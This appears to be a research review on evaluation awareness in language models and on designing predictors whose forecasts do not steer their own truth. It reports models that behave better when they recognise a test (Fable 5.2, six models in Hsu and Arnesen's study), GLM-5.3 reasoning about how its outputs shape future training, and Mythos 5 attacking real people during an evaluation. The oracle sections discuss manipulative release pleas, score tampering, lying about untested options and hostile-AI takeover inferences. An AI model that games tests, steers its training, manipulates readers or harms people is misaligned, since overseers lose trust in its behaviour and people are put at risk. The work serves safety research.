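Earlier studies compared what models say about themselves with what they do, but mostly did not look inside the network. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct method, concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). While the network was doing something else, Lindsey added the pattern of activity that represents a concept, then asked the model whether it noticed anything. When the pattern for text in capital letters was injected, a model could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept."

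Models detected about 20% of injections, with no false positives in the control trials. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a smaller open model did far worse when researchers asked it directly. An injection raised its probability of saying "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a detectable increase but too small to make its answer useful.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how detection works. The injected concept activates features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The base model had no such circuit. Removing stages of training one at a time suggested that preference training creates it, so at least this form of self-monitoring doesn't seem to come from learning to predict text. But the setting is very artificial, and a model can detect an odd pattern in its own activity without having any model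 of how its answers affect the people who read them.

### Recognising a test

Models often notice when they are being tested, though the measured rate depends on what researchers count. Anthropic had an investigator examine the internal activity behind its audit transcripts, then had a judge count those in which recognizing a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results as 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, and criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how this recognition changes what the model does. For the earlier Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for transcripts in which the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The share was highest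 in scenarios about matters like shutdown and high autonomy. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model can represent much more than its written output shows. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They found a direction in each network's activity that separates being told "you are talking to a real user" from being told "you are talking to an AI evaluator", and used it to sort real chat messages from benchmark questions. At each model's best layer, it correctly ranked a random pair of one chat message and one benchmark question more than 70% of the time (chance is 50%). Yet only 0.17% to 6.1% of the models' outputs on an honesty benchmark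 showed any written sign that the model recognized an evaluation, and the internal signal barely predicted which ones.

Heidari and colleagues also followed one family, Olmo3, through its training. The internal distinction already existed in the base models and became clearer with supervised fine-tuning. Signs of recognition in the larger model's output rose from 0.9% in the base version to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Base models could make the internal distinction without connecting either benchmark questions or chat messages with themselves, because the two are different kinds of text and telling them apart helps with prediction.

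The effect of model size on evaluation awareness is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 instruction-tuned models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that awareness grows predictably with size. But that comparison included only one or two sizes from most model families, according to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which found no simple rule that holds across families. In the two families where it found a consistent pattern, the distinction between test and non-test prompts was clearest in late layers of small models and early layers of large ones. Size may also change which cues models use to recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that smaller models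 react to a prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about its context.

Some models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, then told them in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

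Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report slightly different results from OpenAI's. All six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance if the description was right and worsened it if the description was wrong. An agent's guess about the purpose of a test apparently matters more than the fact that it is being tested.

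### Acting on beliefs about their effects

The clearest sign of a model considering its own effects comes from agents. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of routine tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about its future training. For example, it may reason that developers could train on its current output, so a bad action now would make similar actions more likely later. It then takes this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody prompted it to reason this way, and the tasks didn't mention training.

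GLM-5.3 is then steering, because it chooses an output partly for its effect on later models. The goals it protects, though, appear to be the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman guess that the model picked up this habit during reinforcement learning, as it learned to reason about how its work would earn reward. If so, the habit is little evidence of how a predictor that never went through reinforcement learning would behave.

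A model can also be badly wrong about its effects. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

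Mythos 5 reasoned as if its actions had no effect outside the test, and this belief seems to have removed a reason for restraint. That gives us reason to doubt that a system will be safe just because it believes its outputs have no effect on the world. Mythos 5 is an agent pursuing a task, so a forecaster with the same belief might be harmless. But the case shows that a model can correctly answer a question about its effects and still not use that answer when it acts.

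### Do forecasters account for their readers?

None of these experiments tests whether a model changes a forecast because people will read it, and there is very little published evidence on that question. Research on performative prediction has mostly been theory and simulations with simple learners, while research on language-model forecasters has mostly been about accuracy. Hudson's suggestion that a model trained only on history might start to exploit its influence once it has information about that influence remains a conjecture.

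OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports the closest thing to an observation of a system modelling its own effects. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models, and in some examples it considered how training might favour one forecast over another. This reasoning is about how a forecast affects training rather than readers, but a model capable of it is not far from reasoning about which forecast will score best after people have reacted to it.

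A good track record would not show whether an AI system models its own effects. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that even when forecasts shape outcomes, it is always possible to find forecasts that pass demanding calibration tests, including tests that check many overlapping groups of cases separately. For example, if a launch's reaction function has fixed points at 0.2 and 0.9, announcing either probability makes it correct. A forecaster that always announces 0.2 and one that always announces 0.9 would both be perfectly calibrated, though the launches would turn out very differently.

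### A test that would show steering

To detect steering, researchers would have to vary whether anyone reads the forecast and see whether the forecast changes. They could extend the earlier launch test, in which they tell a model how retailers respond, by asking for a forecast in three situations. In the first, nobody publishes anything. In the second, another forecaster publishes 0.8 and the model's own forecast stays sealed, so the true chance is 0.7. In the third, only the model's forecast is published.

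| Model | Nothing published | Another forecaster publishes 0.8 | Its own forecast published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores readers altogether | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Understands readers, but ignores its own effect on them | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Accounts for its own readers to be accurate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Aims for a 0.7 chance of success | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Aims for the best squared-error score | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

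The second situation shows whether the model understands influence at all, and the third shows whether it applies that understanding to itself. A questionnaire about the model's nature could not distinguish the models in the last four rows, because all four might correctly answer that they are forecasters with readers. Some models may simply sound more cheerful in public. Repeating the third situation with more cautious retailers, as in the earlier test, would reveal this, because such a model would still sound cheerful.

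The main difficulty is that a model may recognize the test. It may answer 0.5 if it guesses that the researchers are looking for manipulation, and 0.6 if it guesses that they are grading accuracy. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, relying on a single wording would be unwise. Researchers could tell different groups of copies that the test has different purposes and measure how much the answers change.

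It would be better still to run the experiment in real use. A forecasting site could toss a coin for each question to decide whether to publish the model's forecast or seal it until the outcome is known, and tell the model which before it answers. Random assignment makes the two sets of questions alike on average, so a consistent difference between the forecasts would come from telling the model that its forecast would be published. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across questions, a ten-point difference between the group averages would be twice its standard error with fifty questions in each group. Comparing the published forecasts with the outcomes would then help to show whether the shift brought them closer to the truth or overshot it.

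## Can a question be framed so that its answer does not affect its own truth?

A forecasting site that seals some forecasts at random could also use the sealed ones for training. If only those forecasts counted towards the predictor's score, influencing readers would never improve the score. The predictor could then model itself and its readers' responses accurately, because its safety would depend on the question it answers rather than on lacking that information.

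Researchers have proposed several questions with this aim. For the launch, they have different correct answers.

| Question about the launch | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is success if nobody reads this forecast? | 0.5 |
| How likely is success if retailers fill 60% of their free shelf space? | 0.6 |
| How likely is success in a world without such predictors? | 0.5, if that world is otherwise the same |
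| Which range of chances will still be right after people read it? | 0.5 to 0.6 |

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which an oracle tries to maximize its reward, and at least one message it could write would lead people to release it, after which it would get the maximum reward. Such an oracle will write that message. If its operators always switched it off before reading the answer, it would have no incentive to manipulate them, but also none to answer well.

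The counterfactual oracle design restores the oracle's reason to answer well. After the oracle answers, a random device determines whether the answer is erased. Usually it isn't, and the operators switch the oracle off without a reward before reading the answer. Occasionally the answer is erased before anyone reads it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

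Suppose the device erases 1% of launch forecasts. With squared error, the average penalty for announcing p is

0.01 × [(p − 0.5)² + 0.25].

This formula omits the retailers' response because they read nothing in the scored cases. The launch keeps its 0.5 chance in those cases, so the best announcement is 0.5. When the retailers do read it, the true chance becomes 0.55, and the oracle makes the same five-point error as a predictor that does not model its readers' response. Unlike that predictor, the counterfactual oracle may be able to predict the error.

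Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8, while a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, and more training could not have helped.

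This training is slow. At a 1% erasure rate, a thousand scored launches require a hundred thousand forecasts, and the operators must sometimes do without an answer they badly want. They must also find out the outcome even when the answer is erased. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work and the device erases the answer, they still have to test the treatment.

The operators may respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. Suppose it answers 0.5, and the launch's chance becomes 0.55 once the retailers read that. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer is 0.55, because it is rewarded only when the retailers see the other oracle's forecast instead of its own. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that people may repeat a question without noticing, by rephrasing it or splitting it into parts.

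The same problem can arise when two rival companies run counterfactual oracles and each uses its own random device to decide when to erase an answer. When one oracle's forecast is erased, the retailers almost always still have the other's. Each oracle therefore announces about 0.3 + 0.5 times its rival's forecast, and the two can agree only at about 0.6. SilentCal's oracle and its imagined twin reached the fixed point in the same way. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that the companies could avoid this by sharing one random device. Both forecasts would then be erased together and both oracles would answer 0.5, but the competitors would have to agree to give up their forecasts at the same time.

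Dai's post also explains that the selection has to be random so that the oracle can't predict which answers the device will erase and behave well only in those cases. But random erasure protects only against influence through readers. The oracle might predict that a hostile agent will control its scores, and write whatever that agent would reward. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so an oracle that cares about the score has a reason to tamper with the machine. Ordinary training can't distinguish such an oracle from an honest one as long as neither finds a way to tamper. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* also doubted that erasure would reduce manipulation in systems that aren't boxed oracles, such as those that learn what people want by working with them.

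### Short answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people always read the answer, but the oracle can choose only from a short list. An oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't write a persuasive plea for its release. The operators must reward each answer separately, or the oracle might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

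Using several oracles can bring the danger back. If operators trust messages of up to five bits, they might ask one oracle for the first half of a ten-bit answer and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward the first oracle for it before asking for the second half, but if they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message.

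A short answer can still be self-fulfilling. Suppose a launch oracle can answer only "success" or "failure", and retailers treat these words like forecasts of 1 and 0. "Success" would be right 80% of the time and "failure" 70%, so an oracle that chooses the answer more likely to be right says "success". With the more cautious retailers, whose reaction function is 0.2 + 0.5p, "success" would be right 70% of the time and "failure" 80%, so it says "failure". A one-bit answer can therefore move the launch's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2.

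Armstrong and O'Rourke recognize this problem and recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anybody hears it. For example, an oracle might be asked whether a bank with a 5% chance of failing will fail or survive. If predicting failure would cause a panic that raised the chance to 60%, "survival" would still be the better answer, because it would be right at least 95% of the time. If the panic would make failure certain, an oracle that chose the answer most likely to be right would predict failure and thereby cause it.

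### Asking what follows from a response

Another approach is to make the question conditional on how readers respond. Suppose forecasts affect the launch only through shelf space. Retailers who read a forecast of p fill a share p of their free space, and without a forecast they fill 40%. If they fill a share x, the launch succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5x. The predictor can output a success probability of 0.5 if retailers fill 40%, 0.6 if they fill 60% and 0.7 if they fill 80%. Publishing these numbers may change how much space retailers fill, but all three conditional forecasts remain true.

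*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) identifies when this succeeds. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the response, and nothing else may influence both the response and the outcome. If shoppers also read the forecast and buy more, a forecast conditional on shelf space alone can still affect its own truth. If retailers give more space to products they privately know to be good, the predictor may mistake the effect of quality for an effect of space. Boeken and colleagues proved that, for someone who knows only which things cause which and not how strongly, these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

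In one example, officials facing an epidemic impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the surge. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a high one leads to distancing, which prevents the surge, and a low one lets the surge happen. But the predictor can correctly say that a surge is certain without distancing and impossible with it, because this is true whatever the officials do.

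The question must also describe the response in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing a restaurant for lunch. A forecast of how much the professor will enjoy each restaurant can still influence which dish the professor orders there, and so how good the lunch is. Listing the dishes solves this, but there can be very many of them. Hudson proved that an adviser can still find the best option by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

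### Forecasts that nobody tests

Even when the truth of a conditional forecast does not depend on what its readers do, the predictor can still have a reason to lie. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, so everybody takes Route B, where traffic is easy to predict. The forecast for Route B proves accurate, and nobody checks the one for Route A because nobody drives that way.

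In Hudson's choice between a 50% and a 25% chance of success, the predictor can cut its average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.19 by understating the better option's chance. The user then takes the other option, and the forecast for that option, the only one anyone can test, is correct. Boeken and colleagues also proved that if users may choose their actions in any way, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees a correct forecast even for the option the user takes. For instance, a user might pick the option that is harder to predict whenever the forecasts are honest, and the predictor could then score better by lying about the option the user takes.

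One remedy is for the user to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each penalty by the probability of the option taken. An option with probability π then contributes

π × (penalty/π) = penalty

to the predictor's average. The probability cancels out, so the predictor gains nothing by changing it. But a user who follows this rule must sometimes take a terrible option merely to test a forecast. Giving terrible options a tiny probability makes this rarer, but also means that the predictor needs a huge number of decisions to learn about them.

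Alternatively, the user could reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is. In Hudson's example, an honest answer then gets an average reward of 0.5 and the lie gets 0.25. This makes the predictor recommend the right option but doesn't make its numbers accurate, since forecasts of 90% and 10% would lead to the same choice as accurate ones. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to ever make the worse option more rewarding, which corrects the forecast for the option taken. However, the predictor is now rewarded for the consequences of its answers, which LawZero forbids, and any mistake in describing what the user wants would have the predictor working towards the wrong goal.

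A third method subtracts the part of the penalty that comes from uncertainty. If a predictor announces p for n similar launches and a share s of them succeed, its corrected penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Suppose the predictor announces 1.0 for a hundred launches and 80 succeed. The corrected penalty is 0.038. If it announces 0.6 for another hundred and 60 succeed, the penalty is slightly below zero, which is better. Under ordinary squared error, 1.0 scored best. The correction removes the reward for making launches more predictable, but it needs many similar cases with the same forecast, which a central bank does not have. It also gives no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, because they all score zero on average.

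Hudson's zero-sum competition works here too. Suppose two predictors assess both options, and the user believes the more optimistic forecast for each. If one predictor falsely gives the better option 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the user still takes that option. The false forecast has an error of 0.34 and the honest one 0.25, so the dishonest predictor loses by 0.09. Hudson proved that no other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can secure both the best choice and an honest forecast of its result. Developers are therefore unlikely to create this incentive by accident. Forecasts for rejected options may still be somewhat wrong, because neither predictor gains by correcting them. The user can fix this by choosing at random among the acceptable options, and never has to take a disastrous one.

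### Worlds without predictors

Byrnes preferred to ask how people would probably cure Alzheimer's disease if no advanced AI existed. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell similarly proposed that users ask what will happen if everybody ignores this predictor and all other very good ones, present and future. If they don't like the answer, they would then ask what will happen if they take a particular action. For the launch, the answer to Maxwell's first question is 0.5, provided that ignoring predictors changes nothing else.

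If a question tells a capable predictor to assume that a company will ignore its forecast, the predictor may treat that assumption as evidence about the world. When a company normally reads every forecast, ignoring one suggests that something has happened, such as a scandal at the forecaster or the cancellation of the product. The predictor would then forecast a troubled launch instead of a normal one.

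Hubinger and colleagues worry about a worse inference. People are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so if they do, a model may infer that the most likely explanation is a hostile AI that has secretly taken control. Suppose the model initially assigns a 0.1% probability to such a takeover, and estimates that people would ignore the predictor once in 10,000 cases in an ordinary world but half the time under a hostile AI. Given that people ignored the predictor, the probability of a takeover rises to about 83%, and the model may then predict what the hostile AI would write.

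The premise is less strange if people had promised to ignore the answer whenever a random device produced a certain number. If the device produces that number 1% of the time, chance would explain why they ignored the answer. The premise would then be no evidence of a takeover, provided a hostile AI could not influence the device. But if the model assigns a 50% probability to such an AI rigging the device, its estimate of the chance of a takeover still rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Hubinger and colleagues point out that describing a device as truly random in a prompt cannot guarantee that it is.

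The predictor makes these inferences because it treats the premise as something it has observed. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, users avoid them by setting the answer from outside. An ordinary language model works from text, and text describing a world without predictors is evidence about how that world came about.

Setting aside this one predictor's answer may not be enough, because others may be predicting what it would have said. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the model to predict a world with no powerful AI. They suggest premises that would make such AI unlikely, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. But if the model already gives a 1% chance to a hidden AI that could fake any evidence, a premise less likely than that will mostly lead it to predict that the evidence is fake. A forecast that assumes no chip factories would also be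 of little use to a company planning a product launch.

The model could instead answer only questions about the past, such as what happened between the end of its training data and its own creation. Its answers can't change those events. However, the model's existence shows that somebody went on to build it, and it might make every answer fit that fact. This method also can't forecast future events, such as a launch next month.

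*Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that people in a world without the oracle would still want its answer, so they might build another one. To predict that world, the oracle has to predict what its replacement would say. The replacement might also be asked about a world without itself, and this chain of predictions can end at a fixed point. Developers could stipulate that nobody in the imagined world can build any oracle, but they have no data from such a world to train on.

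They could also replace the missing oracle with a dummy that gives fixed probabilities. The real oracle answers 0.55 if the dummy announces 0.5 for the launch, and 0.6 if it announces 0.6. This stops the chain after one step, but whoever chooses the dummy's number partly determines the answer.

### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

None of these questions asks for the chance of success after the public has read the answer. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that anyone could answer that question correctly, since people would react to the forecast and make it wrong. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 by distinguishing private predictions, which change nothing, from public ones. They and Herbert Simon, in separate papers that year, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously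 on the forecast.

The proof doesn't show how to find such a forecast in a complicated world. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives efficient methods for finding forecasts that pass its calibration tests, even when outcomes don't change smoothly with the forecast. Neither result determines which forecast to announce when several would be correct.

### The wrong world

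In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig argues that users should still deal with the public question. Someone who asks what would happen if nobody read the answer knows that they will read it, so the answer describes a situation that won't occur. If a manager is told 0.5 and publishes it, the launch's actual chance will be 0.55.

Maxwell's suggestion to ask twice is a good reply. Suppose someone hears that a factory will probably burn down if nobody acts, and then installs sprinklers. This doesn't make the forecast false, because it described what would happen without a response, which is what the person needed to know to decide on one. The person can then ask a second, conditional question about the risk of fire with sprinklers. The launch manager could likewise ask for the chance at each level of shelf space, and would get numbers that stay true.

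This reply works when the person who asks also controls the response. The launch manager doesn't control the retailers, and each retailer wants to know what the others will do after reading the same forecast. For the retailers, the 0.5 describes a market that no longer exists, and the conditional answers don't tell them which condition will hold. Heitzig's objection is therefore weak against private advice but much stronger against public forecasts.

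### Answering with a set

Heitzig objects to the oracle's freedom to choose between self-fulfilling answers, not to the public forecast's influence. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct. The 0.8 is unstable, because repeatedly correcting a slightly lower forecast leads down to 0.1, and repeatedly correcting a slightly higher one leads up to 0.9. By picking one of these numbers, the oracle sets the start-up's chance of success using criteria the founder didn't give it.

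Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of numbers rather than a single number. A natural requirement is that the probability resulting from the announcement should be in the set. But the set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so there is no single smallest set to report. The full range from 0 to 1 also always meets it, but is useless as an answer.

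The stricter requirement he adopts allows for what readers do with a set. A founder who hears several numbers may settle on one of them, or on a few, and act on those. Let f(C′) be the chance of success if readers adopt the part C′. The set C must contain exactly the chances that can arise in this way:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The empty set, which represents giving no answer, is a subset of every set. Every valid answer therefore includes the probability when no forecast is given. This supports the reply to Heitzig's objection, since his own construction needs that counterfactual probability as its starting point.

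The smallest such set can be found by starting with no answer, which in the example gives the founder a 0.4 chance, so 0.4 goes in the set. If she reads 0.4, her chance falls to about 0.31, so that goes in too. She might then act on 0.31 alone, which gives about 0.23, or on both numbers, which gives about 0.27, so those are also added. A larger set only allows more readings, so no number ever has to be removed. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest self-consistent set exists.

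The founder's set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered numbers up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because her chance without a forecast is below the unstable point, and the corrections lead down from there. Heitzig also offers a version that starts with 0.4 and all three fixed points and gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. A founder who reads that range ends up with a chance of about 0.41. The oracle has no choice under either rule, but its designers must choose between an answer that discourages her and one that gives her very little information, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

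The result is much simpler if the answer must be an unbroken range. Heitzig assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance, that the chance changes continuously with the forecast, and that announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that its individual numbers would produce. The smallest valid range then runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. For the launch, the answer is therefore

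0.5 to 0.6.

If retailers act on the bottom of this range, the launch has a 0.55 chance, and if they act on the top, it has a 0.6 chance. If they ignore the forecast, the chance is 0.5. All three probabilities fall within the range. With the more cautious retailers, the answer becomes 0.4 to 0.5.

A set of probabilities can be correct even when no single forecast can be, as in the hypothetical hospital where staff prevent every readmission forecast at 50% or more. Heitzig's method starts with a probability of 1, because without a forecast the patient is certain to be readmitted. Announcing that forecast leads staff to prevent the readmission, so the method adds 0 to the set and stops. The answer is true, but the staff learn from it only that the outcome depends on them.

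The method removes the choice between fixed points, but it still needs good estimates. For the nervous depositors whose reaction function is 2p − 0.1, the smallest range is 11% to 100% if the bank's chance of failing without a forecast is 11%, but 0% to 9% if that chance is 9%. An error of two percentage points in estimating that chance could lead the oracle to publish a range that includes certain failure, and depositors might well panic.

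A predictor could also change the published range by misreporting how people would react, so training still has to make those estimates honest. LawZero's scaffold needs a written rule for choosing among fixed points, and Heitzig proposes picking the smallest set as a rule that leaves no discretion. His design searches for that set outside the network and grades the network only on its estimates of what would follow each possible answer. But outcomes can be observed only for the answer people read, and Heitzig lists estimating what would follow the others as an open problem.
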